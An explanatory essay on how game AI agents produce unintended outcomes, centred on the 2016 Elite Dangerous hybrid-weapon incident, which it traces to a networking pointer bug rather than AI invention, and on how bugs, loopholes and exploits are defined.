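# Unintended strategies of game AI agents, and how bugs are told apart from emergent behaviour

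## Game agents, crafting systems and unintended outcomes

A game agent is a program that observes the situation in a game and chooses actions. Game agents sometimes do things their designers never planned. For example, a program may win with a move that experts took for a mistake, or a computer-controlled enemy may have a weapon that isn't in the game's data. Onlookers tend to call this either a bug, meaning that the code did something other than what its programmers intended, or emergent behaviour, meaning that simpler rules interacted to produce something nobody had written in. The two labels imply different causes, and onlookers can easily pick one before looking at how the agent works.

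The most familiar agents are non-player characters (NPCs), such as guards, shopkeepers and enemy pilots, which the game's own software controls. Others take the place of a human player, like a chess program or a research system that learns to play a video game from scratch. Both kinds act in an environment, which is everything around the agent, including other players and the game's rules, physics, code and interfaces as the programmers implemented them, even where that differs from the design. If a designer meant a wall to be solid but the code leaves a gap in it, the gap is part of the environment, and an agent that receives only the state of the game may be unable to tell the gap from a door.

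### Four kinds of agent, and what "finding" a strategy means

Most NPCs in commercial games follow a script. A common form is the behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions. A guard's tree might tell it to attack if it sees the player, otherwise to walk towards any noise it hears, and otherwise to patrol. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) describes how Unreal Engine 5, a widely used toolkit for building games, has a controller that periodically checks the tree against the current state of the game to choose the next action. Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* that scripts make characters consistent but also limit them to what somebody thought of before release. So if a player reports that a scripted guard "found" a strategy, this means that a rule fired in circumstances its author had not pictured. The result can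 look clever or idiotic. Two guards who both walk towards noise might circle a pillar forever, each following the other's footsteps, even though nobody scripted them to circle.

A search-based agent works out its move during play by trying moves in a model of the game, considering the replies and scoring the resulting positions. The classic method for two-player board games is minimax, which *Tic-Tac-Toe*, an online tutorial, defines as picking the move with the best worst-case outcome, assuming that both sides play perfectly. The programmer supplies the rules, the scoring and the procedure, but not the move itself, so "found" has a fairly exact meaning: the move led to the highest-scoring line the program examined. Minimax does not learn from experience, and it plays the same way against a beginner as against a master. Some NPCs also use a little search. Mian and colleagues count action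 planners among the traditional scripted systems, but a planner can put the designer's actions into an order that the designer never wrote.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The reward is a number, often the game score. Training gradually changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick its next action. An agent "finds" a strategy when an earlier version performs part of it by chance and gets more reward, so training makes those actions more frequent. The agent doesn't have to represent the strategy as a plan, and its programmer doesn't have to understand it. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. He gave it the rules, a general sense of direction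 and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but didn't specify how much each feature should count or whether it should count for or against.

The newest kind of agent runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate more text. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*, Hu and Huang (2024) divide these agents into memory, reasoning, and an interface that converts the game into input for the model and the model's output into an action. Of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues analysed, 24 used a simple design. The software combines the character's persona, the recent conversation, the state of the world and some rules into one prompt, and the model returns a line of dialogue or a description of an action.

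The word "found" is especially ambiguous with these agents. The model may have derived a trick from the rules in its prompt or learned it from its training text, since players have been writing guides to popular games for decades. It is often impossible to tell which from a transcript alone. Few of the characters in the study by Mian and colleagues could have developed a trick over many sessions, because only 31 per cent of the systems had long-term memory.

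Real games combine different kinds of AI. In *Killer on Board*, one of the systems in the same study, a behaviour tree switches the character between states while a language model generates the dialogue. An odd remark would therefore come from the language model and an odd change of state from the behaviour tree, even though the player sees one character.

### Reward, policy and self-play in a set of matchboxes

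Reward and policy are easiest to see in a machine with no computer in it. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of its 287 boxes stands for one position that the opening player can meet, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. To get the machine's move, the operator shakes the box for the current position and tips it forward. The colour of the first bead to reach the front determines the move.

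The policy is the number of beads of each colour in each box. The reward depends on the result of the game. In MENACE's first tournament, a win added three beads of the chosen colour to every open box, a draw added one, and a defeat removed one. The box for the empty board starts with four beads each for corner, side and centre, so each opening has a one in three chance. If the machine opens in the centre and wins, that box then holds seven centre beads out of fifteen, and the chance of a centre opening rises to 47 per cent. After a defeat, it would hold three out of eleven, or 27 per cent. The boxes for the machine's fourth move start with only one bead per colour, so a single defeat can remove a move permanently. Michie wanted late moves to change faster because they are probably more responsible for the result.

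Even this machine does things its operator did not intend. Oliver Child built a version with 304 boxes, wrote a simulation of it, and reported the results in Chalkdust's *Menace*. He first had it play hundreds of games against a program that placed its counters at random. Afterwards it sometimes made irrational moves against Child himself. The random opponent had often failed to block an obvious line, so poor moves had won games and gained beads. The machine lost so often against a perfect opponent that some boxes ran out of beads. When the box for the empty board ran out, the machine could not make its first move. Child put more beads in that box, and the machine then took longer to learn.

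The bead rules worked as written in both cases. The irrational moves came from the environment, which here includes a careless opponent, and the box emptied because the reward scheme removes a bead for every defeat.

Self-play replaces the outside opponent with a copy of the learner, or with a second learner that improves alongside it. Michie's computer version, on a Pegasus 2, played both sides at about a game a second. With both sides learning, it reached near-expert play within minutes, after a few hundred games. Self-play is attractive partly because a trick that only beats a careless opponent stops working once the opponent learns to counter it.

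*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by self-play. Over 40 days of training, it arrived at the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver explains that the process keeps whatever works well at the time, and millions of these "micro discoveries" accumulate.

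The program's predecessor, AlphaGo, which combined learning with search, produced the best-known single case of an unplanned outcome. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a kind of move on the fifth line of the board that Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth. According to Silver, some players thought the operator must have made a mistake. They were wrong, and top players now treat the move as reasonable.

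### Why building systems produce surprises

In Go, an agent can only place stones. Many video games also let it make its own equipment, and this is where unplanned outcomes are most common. *Crafting in Games* (Grow, Dickinson et al., 2017) defines a crafting system as the set of game mechanics through which a player creates virtual objects. Its examples from the building game Minecraft include both making a pickaxe and placing blocks. The designers specified the pickaxe and its ingredients in a recipe, so any surprise must come from what players do with it. They also wrote the blocks and the rules for placing them, but nobody has listed the structures that players can build with blocks.

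Nintendo's adventure game *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* takes the second approach further than most. Players stick objects together, and the game simulates the physics of what they have made. *How Nintendo did the impossible with Tears of the Kingdom's physics system* (Francis, 2024), which reports on a talk by the developers, describes a wheel as having three rigid parts: the wheel itself, a motor and a shaft. The motor turns the wheel through the shaft, and friction with the ground moves the vehicle, so the game needs no code for any particular car.

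The developers also wanted players to be able to cook anywhere, but a cooking pot on a slope would spill, so they gave the portable pot a joint at its base that let it adapt to the terrain. Players then used the joint as extra suspension for vehicles and as an arm for robots. These players were all human, so the surprise came from the parts and the rules for joining them, and an AI agent playing the same game would have had the same opportunities.

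In Nintendo's *Ask the Developer, The Legend of Zelda* (2023), the director, Hidemaro Fujibayashi, said the team hoped players would surprise them with something they had never thought of. The producer, Eiji Aonuma, had played the game from start to finish about 20 times and admitted that he still did not know all the combinations. Designers therefore welcome many unintended outcomes. But combination rules multiply faults just as easily. Francis reports that early in development, the team moved some objects with hand-made animation instead of physics. These objects behaved as if they had infinite mass, and when they hit physics-driven ones, things broke or went flying. The team eventually put everything that moved under the physics system.

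Nobody can check every combination in such a system by hand. Suppose a spaceship has eight slots, each slot takes any of ten modules, and each module comes in five modified versions. That makes 50 choices per slot and 50⁸ complete builds, or about 3.9 × 10¹³. A studio that tested a million builds a day would need about 107,000 years to test them all.

The figure counts slots as distinct, so a cannon at the front differs from the same cannon at the back. If position made no difference, there would be about 1.65 billion builds, and the studio would finish in four and a half years. A large number of builds does not produce surprises by itself. If every module only added its own effect, 400 measurements (50 choices in each of 8 slots) would be enough to predict every build.

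Testing becomes difficult when parts affect one another. Testing every pair of choices in every pair of slots takes 70,000 tests, or less than two hours at a million tests a day. Sets of four take 437.5 million tests, or well over a year, and sets of five take about 48 years. A studio can therefore know every part and every pair thoroughly and still not know what a particular set of five does together.

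A learning agent does not try every build either, but it has less need to, because its policy shifts towards whatever has earned reward and it soon plays few games with losing builds. Human testers mostly try what they expect players to try, so an agent can end up using builds that no tester had a reason to try.

A software fault can also produce strange objects from outside that space, which the combination rules do not allow. For example, according to PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs*, the hybrid weapons that NPCs carried in the space game Elite Dangerous came from no crafting recipe. To the player being attacked, such a weapon looks much the same as an ingenious legal build, because either way an enemy has something that nobody expected it to have. The player may not be able to tell whether the agent brought it about, the software failed, or both.

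## The Elite Dangerous superweapons of 2016

Elite Dangerous is a multiplayer space game from the British studio Frontier Developments. Players fly ships around the Milky Way alongside NPC pirates, bounty hunters and police. On 26 May 2016, Frontier released a large update, 2.1, called The Engineers. Over the next few days, players met NPCs with weapons that nobody at the studio had designed, and several news sites incorrectly reported that the game's AI had invented them. One of Frontier's programmers published a detailed explanation, which traces the weapons to a wrong memory address.

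### From the update to the patch

The Engineers are characters at planetary bases who modify a player's ship in exchange for materials. They can give a weapon more ammunition or an unusual effect, such as a heat attack. Frontier Developments briefly mentioned in its launch notes that NPC ships could use modified modules. According to the same notes, an automatic system now equips each NPC based on its type, rank and ship, so NPCs don't have to earn their weapons as players do. In *Engineers 2.1 Beta* (2016), a thread on a player-run forum, one tester had heard from Frontier that NPCs would rarely carry modifications, and wondered how rarely.

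NPC pilots also got better. A pre-launch post on the game's community site, signed Michael, announced modest changes for the low and middle ranks and a much bigger improvement at the top. Skilled pilots would save their missiles until the target's shields were down. They would make fewer deliberate mistakes than the lower ranks, flee when their own shields failed, and return once the shields had recharged. Michael also warned players who liked to fly backwards in combat that the more skilled AI had "learned a new response". He evidently didn't mean machine learning, since he introduced all of these as changes Frontier was adding to the game.

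Players quickly began to complain. Mein-MMO's *Elite Dangerous* reported that high-level NPCs could sometimes destroy a player with a single shot, and quoted a complaint about a "crazy, extreme Bruce Lee AI". According to Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016), NPCs also interdicted players much more often, pulling them out of fast travel and into a fight. Some attacked players who had no bounty on their heads and no cargo worth stealing. Many players, including experienced ones, no longer dared to fly anything except a combat ship or a very fast one.

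On Tuesday 31 May, Frontier Developments removed almost all Engineers upgrades from NPCs through a server-side change that could take effect the same day. The main reason Frontier gave was that fights with high-ranked NPCs, which were meant to be challenging, had become so hard that they spoiled the game. In the same announcement, Frontier separately mentioned reports of "bugged or cheating weapons". It opened one forum thread to collect evidence about these weapons and another for unprovoked attacks.

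Zac Antonaci, Frontier's head of community, then gave a first diagnosis in Frontier Developments' *News NPC AI update*, saying that some kind of networking issue had mixed up the properties of different weapons and produced, for example, a railgun with the fire rate of a pulse laser. Frontier released the patch on Friday 3 June. Brett C's *Patch Notes Update Elite Dangerous* listed "Fix NPCs ending up with overpowered hybrid weapons" as one of four changes to NPCs. Eurogamer reported that Frontier also refunded the insurance costs of everyone who had lost a ship since the update, without trying to work out which ships the hybrids had destroyed.

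### The headlines and Frontier's own words

Antonaci's post said the networking issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities", which was easy to misread. Game developers often use "the AI" to mean the computer-controlled characters, and in that sense Antonaci was only reporting that NPCs had ended up with merged weapons. Taken literally, though, the phrase describes an AI that merges weapons as soon as it can. Antonaci may have seen the risk of misreading, because he added that the team didn't think the AI "became sentient in a Skynet-style uprising", a reference to the computer system that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

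If the joke was meant to calm people down, it didn't work, and several outlets reported that the AI had created the weapons itself. The best example is Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016), which quotes Antonaci on the networking issue, but only after stating that the AI "was crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended". MCV's *Frontier pulls new feature after Elite's AI hunts players* repeated the claim, crediting Kotaku, and concluded that better AI gives developers many opportunities to create "emergent experiences". Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?* went further, saying that the AI "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself".

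The new crafting system made the story more plausible. Frontier's launch notes list NPCs only as users of modified modules, but UploadVR's *Elite Dangerous Developers Accidentally Create A Skynet-Style Rogue AI* said the AI had access to crafting, which suggests that NPCs experimented with recipes until they found a devastating weapon. Even PC Gamer, which had ruled out crafting recipes, wrote that the AI "was building" the hybrids.

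Some outlets came closer to the actual cause. Despite its headline, PCGamesN's *Elite fights back against AI's "Skynet style uprising"* attributed the weapons to "a series of unconnected factors". Massively OP pointed readers to a technical breakdown of the fault, but incorrectly summarised it as modifications letting weapons combine values without the usual checks, which the hybrids had in fact passed.

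### A pointer to the wrong weapon

Mark Allen (2016) gives the fullest account in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, a thread on Frontier's forum. Allen was a programmer on the game and had written the code in question. His post was public by 1 June, when a player copied it into *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016), a thread on another forum. Anyone who wrote about the weapons on the day of the patch could therefore have read it.

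Allen first explains how the game stores its equipment. Each ship module has blocks of data covering properties such as power consumption, health and, for a weapon, how it fires. The weapon block has about 40 to 50 values, from obvious ones such as range and rate of fire to obscure ones such as how fast a laser beam fades after the pilot releases the trigger. The game accepts almost any combination. In Allen's example, changing a pulse laser's rounds per shot to 12 would turn it into a laser shotgun. Players, NPCs and space stations use the same system.

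A weapon finds its block through a pointer, which is the address of a place in the computer's memory. The pointer is cached, meaning that the weapon stores the address instead of looking it up each time it needs a value. This is faster, but if the stored address is wrong, the weapon will read data that belongs to something else.

Before the update, the pointer led to data that the game had loaded from its files. The Engineers allowed two railguns to have different values, so Allen changed the system to let the pointer also lead to a new block, which the game built from a standard weapon plus a set of modifiers. Ideally, the existing code could read either kind of block without being rewritten. Allen says this worked in theory and also in practice, until "a few naughty NPC's got into the mix".

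The trouble with NPCs came from how the game divides work between computers. When several players are in the same place, one player's machine has authority over a given NPC, meaning roughly that it runs the NPC and sends updates to the other machines. If that player flies out of range, authority passes to another player's machine. A memory address on one computer is useless on another, so each machine needs its own correct pointers.

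Allen leaves out some of the details of what happened next, but he attributes the bug to a specific sequence of events during the transfer, some performance optimisations, and his own slight misunderstanding of an obscure networking function. Together, these left the weapon, a railgun, with all the correct railgun data but a cached pointer to some other weapon's data. Transfers had already caused at least one similar problem. Frontier's launch notes include a fix for cargo that lacked the data it needed if authority changed hands before the cargo had appeared.

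A dangling pointer is one that no longer leads to the right data, and Allen says these aren't that uncommon. Normally the memory it leads to now holds something unrelated, so the program reads nonsense and may crash or trip a sanity check meant to catch impossible values. Here, to Allen's surprise, the pointer always led to valid weapon data. Every value was reasonable because it was the right value for some weapon in the game.

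A stricter check on the values might not have helped much, because the game allowed almost any combination of them. A railgun that fires 12 rounds at once is strange, but so is a laser shotgun, and the system permitted both. To catch the fault, the program would have had to check whether the block belonged with the weapon. Another programmer in the thread remarked that this is why programmers usually prefer a program to crash, since a crash is at least obvious.

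### The railgun that fired like a slugshot

Allen's main example is a railgun whose pointer led to the data for a slugshot, a shotgun-like weapon that fires 12 projectiles at a time. He writes that the railgun "thought it was a slugshot". More literally, two parts of the program used different information.

The code that used the cached pointer read the slugshot's values. It calculated when to fire and how much ammunition, power and heat a slugshot would need, then sent an order for 12 shots to the weapon manager. This part of the game doesn't use the cached pointer and still listed the weapon as a railgun, so it fired 12 railgun shots.

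The same mix-up removed the usual limits on so much firepower. One player in the thread asked why these NPCs didn't run out of power or explode from the heat, and another replied that the heat and power came from the "other" weapon. This fits Allen's account. If a railgun normally fires one shot at a time, the hybrid fired twelve times as many shots as a railgun while drawing only the power and producing only the heat of a slugshot.

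The fault could combine almost any two weapons. While testing, Allen also saw cannons that fired as fast as multi-cannons. His favourite was a huge plasma accelerator that used a beam laser's data and so fired on every frame. At 60 frames a second, that would be 60 shots a second.

Many of these weapons did no damage, however. Depending on which machine the fault occurred on, the extra shots could be purely visual, and Allen describes real damage as the rarer outcome. So a player might see an impossible weapon, lose the ship a few seconds later, and blame that weapon when a good pilot had destroyed the ship with ordinary missiles.

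Players' own ships never developed the fault. Allen explains that NPCs and players follow the same combat rules, but only NPCs pass from one machine to another, because players can't move out of range of themselves.

This may also be why nobody reported the hybrids during the beta test, which lasted two weeks according to GameRevolution's *The Engineers*. The fault required at least two players' machines, modified weapons in the session, and an NPC that passed from one machine to another in a particular way. One tester in Allen's thread had tested mostly alone or in a private group, and mostly on missions, so he thought he would almost certainly have missed it. Another had spent the beta on the Engineers themselves and hadn't considered NPC combat a priority.

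### Three causes and one remedy

The NPCs' better piloting, their engineered weapons and their hybrid weapons had separate causes, and only the hybrid weapons came from the pointer fault. To players, all of this looked like one problem, that NPCs had suddenly become lethal, and the press mostly treated it as one too.

Frontier wanted the better piloting and kept it. Antonaci insisted that the AI had "in no way been reduced" and called it glorious. Players were still complaining about it under his post after the engineered weapons had gone. One casual player wrote that he could no longer get an enemy in front of his ship, and that a single defeat by a pirate had cost him 3.6 million in insurance, or about two days of play. The patch made top-ranked NPCs somewhat rarer but did not make them fly any worse.

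The engineered weapons were also deliberate. Frontier had decided to let NPCs use modified modules, and the modules worked, but they made the game too hard for many players, so Frontier reversed the decision within a week. Antonaci left open the possibility of giving a few high-end modifications back to the highest-ranked NPCs once the balance was right. Studios often make balance changes like this without finding a fault in the code.

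Frontier's first remedy made the engineered weapons and the hybrids hard to tell apart. Allen writes that the frequency of the pointer fault more or less depended on how many modified weapons were in the session, so when Frontier took modified weapons away from NPCs on 31 May, the hybrids became rarer even though the fault remained. Outside observers saw the superweapons become less common after Frontier removed the crafted weapons, and could reasonably conclude that crafting had produced them. Antonaci's remark that the engineered stats had compounded the problem probably strengthened that impression, although it concerned how much damage the hybrids did, not where they came from.

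The "hunting" in the headlines had separate causes from the superweapons. Players were being interdicted more often, and the patch notes also list a fix for NPCs that were supposed to attack only opposing political powers but attacked players on the same side. NPCs with that fault would start unfair fights even when armed with ordinary lasers.

### What the NPCs contributed

The game assigned each NPC its equipment, and the fault then changed how a weapon worked when authority over the NPC passed to another machine, so the NPCs did not choose the hybrid weapons. An NPC could presumably set off a transfer by flying out of one player's range, but nothing in Allen's account connects its decisions about where to fly with what the transfer might do to its guns. One part of the program had data for a slugshot and the other had a railgun, so no part described a 12-shot railgun that an NPC could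 have selected.

The NPCs also did not learn to use the hybrids. One way to test whether an agent has selected a behaviour is to check whether success makes the agent more likely to repeat it, as the beads MENACE gained for a win did. Frontier's descriptions of its NPCs include no such mechanism. According to Allen's account, hybrids became more common when there were more modified weapons around, and destroying ships did not make a hybrid more likely to appear again.

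The fault probably produced weak weapons too. If a railgun could pick up a slugshot's data, a slugshot could presumably pick up a railgun's and fire a single pellet. Allen doesn't mention such a case, and players would have had little reason to report one. They complained about the hybrids that killed them, so their complaints would make the NPCs seem good at choosing combinations even if the combinations were arbitrary.

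The superweapons were a bug in the ordinary sense, because the fault was in the weapons and the networking. The AI in these NPCs mattered mainly because it made them dangerous to begin with. A gun turret with no pilot might have developed the same hybrid weapons if it used the same weapon data and authority over it moved between machines in the same way.

### The case in the records of AI failures

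The crafting story persisted after the patch. In October 2016, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) included the entry "Game NPCs designed unauthorized superweapons" in a timeline of AI failures, with the Kotaku UK article as its source. The paper warns that most media reports of AI failure turn out to have other causes on closer examination, and it describes its list as "curated to only mention failures of intended intelligence". By that standard the entry should not be there, because the intelligence Frontier intended its NPCs to have was for flying and fighting, and if anything it worked too well.

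The case is also listed as *Incident 38* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. The entry's title, "Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game", is reasonable enough, but its description is of an AI system that "went rogue and began to create weapons". A longer description in the database adds that the update allowed the AI system to develop the game's adversaries, but Frontier's programmers did that work. The entry dates the incident to 2 June in one place and to 26 May, the day of the update, in another.

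The entry's labels for severity ("negligible") and intent ("accident") are reasonable. Other labels follow from the mistaken description. The entry lists the application as procedural content generation, the automatic creation of game content, which would fit a program that designs weapons. It lists the technique only as "Game AI" and the level of autonomy as unknown.

The database also applies several classification schemes, which disagree about the kind of failure. One puts the case under "specification", a category for systems whose behaviour did not align with their designers' true intentions, which would cover nearly any bug. Another, which a machine filled in, puts it under lack of capability or robustness and lists the AI as the main cause. This second classification excludes the possibility that the AI worked correctly and the software underneath it failed.

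All eleven reports attached to the entry are press articles or later round-ups, such as "Top 10 AI failures of 2016". Allen's post is not among them. The closest is the Massively OP article, which mentions that a detailed technical breakdown exists.

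## What counts as a bug in a game

The hybrid weapons in Elite Dangerous were easy to classify as a bug once the programmer responsible explained that a pointer led to the wrong data. Most odd events in games come without such an explanation, so a player who sees one has to guess what the designers intended. Sometimes the designers themselves haven't decided what they want.

A bug is a mismatch between what software does and what its makers meant it to do. A patient programmer can usually work out what the software does from its code. What the makers intended is the specification, whether or not they wrote it down. Without a specification, even surprising or annoying behaviour isn't a bug.

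### A program that adds instead of multiplying

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) describes a programmer who wants to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. The program then adds correctly every time. Suppose a game has the same mistake in its damage formula, which should multiply the attacker's strength by the weapon's power. With strength 3 and power 5, the victim loses 8 points of health instead of 15. The 8 doesn't look suspicious, since a game could just as well add the two numbers, and a tester who tried strength 2 and power 2 would get 4 either way. Only somebody who knows that the designers wanted multiplication can call the result a bug.

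Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can't malfunction in the way a car or a camera can. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An object dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor that has lost a few teeth and sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions if it does its job but has a harmful and avoidable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

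One starter motor can be worse than others of the same model, but every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so if one copy adds instead of multiplying, they all do. "On Malfunctioning Software" therefore attributes the mistake to the design and holds the designer responsible. It allows only that a type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, if it has a side effect that a comparable program could avoid while doing the same job.

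One of their cases comes from EVE Online, another multiplayer space game. A 2008 patch used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needed to start. Several thousand computers could no longer start up. Every copy of the patch had the same flaw, so they trace the fault to the design.

De Haas and Houkes (2025) object in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that this view treats a program as a self-contained unit that gives its engineer complete control over the machine. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and so many activities go into creating and running it that its performance can vary even when the hardware is sound and the design has no error. Online games seem to fit this description well, since what one player sees depends partly on the network and on other players' machines. But the dispute is mostly about responsibility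 and what kind of thing software is. Both sides need a standard for how the software should perform, and the code alone doesn't provide one.

A specification, unlike an ordinary description, also determines whether the thing it describes is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, who says a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Suppose a fan's map of a game level and the designer's plan are identical, and both show a wall that is missing from the game. The fan will correct the map, which only describes the level, but the designer will correct the game, because the plan is its specification.

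Some specifications are exact. Turner's *Computational Intention* gives the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its specification is that, for any numbers x and y, if the program returns z, then z is their greatest common divisor. Even so, no mathematical proof can establish that a physical machine running the program meets this specification, and people can only find out by experiment. Game studios rarely have anything so precise to test against. "This wall is solid" comes close, but Frontier wanted fights with high-ranked NPCs to be challenging, and two testers could easily disagree about whether the game achieved that.

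### Implementation bugs, loopholes and missing constraints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chain from what people want, through a specification and an algorithm, to source code, machine code and a running program. Errors can occur at any step, and where they occur affects what an agent can do with the result.

In an implementation bug, the designers' rule is fine but the code doesn't follow it. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the game publisher Electronic Arts created one on purpose in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), to find out whether learning agents could help test games. They built a small map in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from walking through an object. A scripted agent kept to its prepared routes and never went through the wall. A learning agent, rewarded for approaching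 its goal and penalised equally for moving away, learned to walk straight through it.

In a design loophole, the code follows the rules as written, but the rules allow something the designers would have forbidden. For example, some players of the online role-playing game EverQuest died on purpose until their characters had lost several levels. They then fought low-level opponents with the equipment and skills of a much stronger character. The code for dying and losing levels presumably worked properly.

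A missing constraint is a rule that nobody wrote down because human players would follow it anyway. In a hypothetical game, the ingredients for a dagger cost 9 coins and a shopkeeper buys the finished dagger for 10. If each dagger takes ten seconds, a player can earn 360 coins an hour. The designers see no need to limit the trade, because most people would get bored and stop long before the hour was over. A learning agent doesn't get bored, and it plays much faster. Bergdahl and colleagues ran their agents at about 30,000 actions a second in total, which they equate with 3,000 human players. At that rate, their agents could make the dagger trade more than a million times an hour.

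Such an agent also can't tell that the trade isn't how the game is meant to be played. Bergdahl and colleagues note that learning agents, unlike human testers, start without knowing how the designers want people to play. They consider this an advantage in testing because it helps the agents find exploits.

Designers probably can't write all these constraints down, and Floridi and colleagues describe a similar problem with cameras. If a camera's function were to take pictures without burning the user, it would also have to include not interfering with other appliances, not smelling bad, not making distracting noises, and so on without end. They conclude that not burning the user is a constraint on how the camera does its job and not part of the job. Their example of an oven that scorched the kitchen floor is even closer to the dagger trade. The oven cooked food properly and none of its parts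 had failed, but the manufacturer had not fitted an adequate heat shield underneath.

The line between a loophole and a missing constraint isn't sharp. The designers of EverQuest probably assumed that players would try to stay alive, so deliberate dying looks like a missing constraint, but it was human players who did it. The distinction matters most when a studio puts a learning agent into a game that people have played for years. By then, players will have found many of the loopholes, but they won't have exposed a missing constraint if they all behaved as if it were there.

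### Bugs seen from outside

Players usually can't inspect the code, so they have to describe bugs by their symptoms. *What Went Wrong* (Lewis, Whitehead and Wardrip-Fruin, 2010) does this systematically and divides failures in games into temporal and non-temporal ones. Roughly, an observer has to watch for a while to recognise a temporal failure but can recognise a non-temporal one, such as an object outside the map, from a single moment.

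In *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games*, Backus (2025) collected cases of bugs and glitches from players' YouTube videos and gave them names such as "Invalid value change". The taxonomy also covers characters that behave stupidly. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) gives an example from the ghost-hunting game Phasmophobia, where a ghost got stuck on a piece of furniture while the players laughed at it.

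These categories presuppose a specification. A value is invalid only if somebody has decided which values are valid, and a ghost that stands still is stupid only if the designers wanted it to chase people. The categories also don't identify the cause of a bug. A railgun that fires 12 shots at once looks the same whether a pointer is wrong or somebody typed 12 into a data file by mistake.

*We'll Fix It in Post* (2021) points out that the taxonomy misses subtler bugs because it relies mainly on gameplay videos and articles about players' complaints. The paper instead examines the notes that studios publish with their updates. In August 2019, the notes for the online game Warframe listed a fix for players who could not complete a certain test after falling off the starting platform. The same line appeared in September, so the first fix had presumably failed. Update notes are also evidence of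 a specification that the studio may never have published. These notes show that the designers did not want a fall from the platform to make the test impossible.

### Exploits and cheating

An exploit is the use of a bug or loophole to gain an advantage. Bergdahl and colleagues instead define exploits as a class of bugs that give a player an unfair advantage. That definition would exclude the deliberate deaths in EverQuest, because the code worked. It also requires the advantage to be unfair, and players disagree about what is unfair.

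The disagreement is especially intense in professional play. Backus summarises a study by Irwin and Naweed of tournaments in the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, where some players had used known bugs to win matches or whole tournaments. Defenders say that these players altered nothing in the game and merely explored every opportunity it offered. They also say that anyone else who knew about the bug could have used it, but this argument is weakened because a player who discovers a useful bug has a good reason to keep it secret.

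The more plausible objection to exploits is that they go against the spirit of the game, even if no written rule forbids them. Some critics go further and call any advantage over another player cheating, but taken literally, that would include better aim. Tournament organisers have settled part of the argument with written rules. According to Backus, some tournaments explicitly ban certain bugs and others rely on a gentleman's agreement. If the rules don't mention a bug, organisers may be unable to punish a team for using it, although fans may still turn against the team.

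Views on what counts as cheating differ even more when people play alone. Backus reports Consalvo's finding that some players think cheating requires another player as a victim, while others count reading a walkthrough or getting help from a friend as cheating. Speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, look for glitches and share them, but they also have categories of run that forbid glitches. Cheating therefore seems to depend on what the players have agreed to, which can be stricter or looser than what the code allows. An agent that has learned from reward alone has made no such agreement, so it is misleading to say that it cheats when it uses a fault in a game engine.

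### When the specification is silent or changes

Some outcomes are hard to classify because the designers had no view about them at the time. In Capcom's fighting game Street Fighter II (1991), a blow briefly leaves its victim unable to act, so a well-timed second blow can land before the victim can block. According to the usual account, the producer Noritaka Funamizu noticed that extra hits were possible while checking a bonus stage for bugs, and left them in because he thought the timing was too difficult to be of much use to players. Players mastered the timing, and these combinations, or combos, became a standard part of fighting games. Later versions of Street Fighter II counted the hits and awarded points for them.

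Nobody at Capcom had specified whether a player should be able to escape the second blow, so the combos didn't contradict any specification when Funamizu first noticed them. They were an accident that became a feature when the designers decided to keep them.

In the shooter Quake (1996), players can "rocket jump" by jumping and firing a rocket at the floor. The explosion pushes away anything near it, including the player who fired, so the player loses some health but rises much higher than usual and can reach places that an ordinary jump can't. The developers had not foreseen this use of the rules. It was not an implementation bug, because explosions pushed things as they should, and it was hardly a loophole if the developers had no wish to forbid it. Later shooters such as Team Fortress 2 were designed with rocket jumping in mind.

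Specifications can also become stricter. Floridi and colleagues describe a case in which designers overlook a situation when they write the requirements, so testers never try it. Once somebody discovers the problem, the designers fix the program and add the situation to the specification, and people then say the old version malfunctioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a change in the other direction, in which the specification of Gmail's "resend" function emerged from an earlier incorrect design or use.

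The definition of a bug can account for changes in what designers intend if it refers to the specification at a particular date. Rocket jumping was unplanned in 1996 but was part of the design of some later games.

### Is "bug" only the designer's verdict?

A sceptic can go further and conclude from these cases that "bug" describes only the designers' verdict, not the program. If a bug is a mismatch with the specification, and the designers can fill in or rewrite the specification whenever they like, then they can turn a bug into a feature without changing the code.

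Backus describes two glitches that Švelch studied in Electronic Arts games, and they seem to support the sceptic. Both games sold advantages for real money, and both glitches gave players similar advantages for free. One glitch let players fire rockets from any weapon, and the company quickly called it a cheat. The other let players collect useful materials with less time and effort, and the company called it a feature. According to Backus, the company treated them differently because the second glitch still took some time, so players still had a reason to pay for an instant upgrade.

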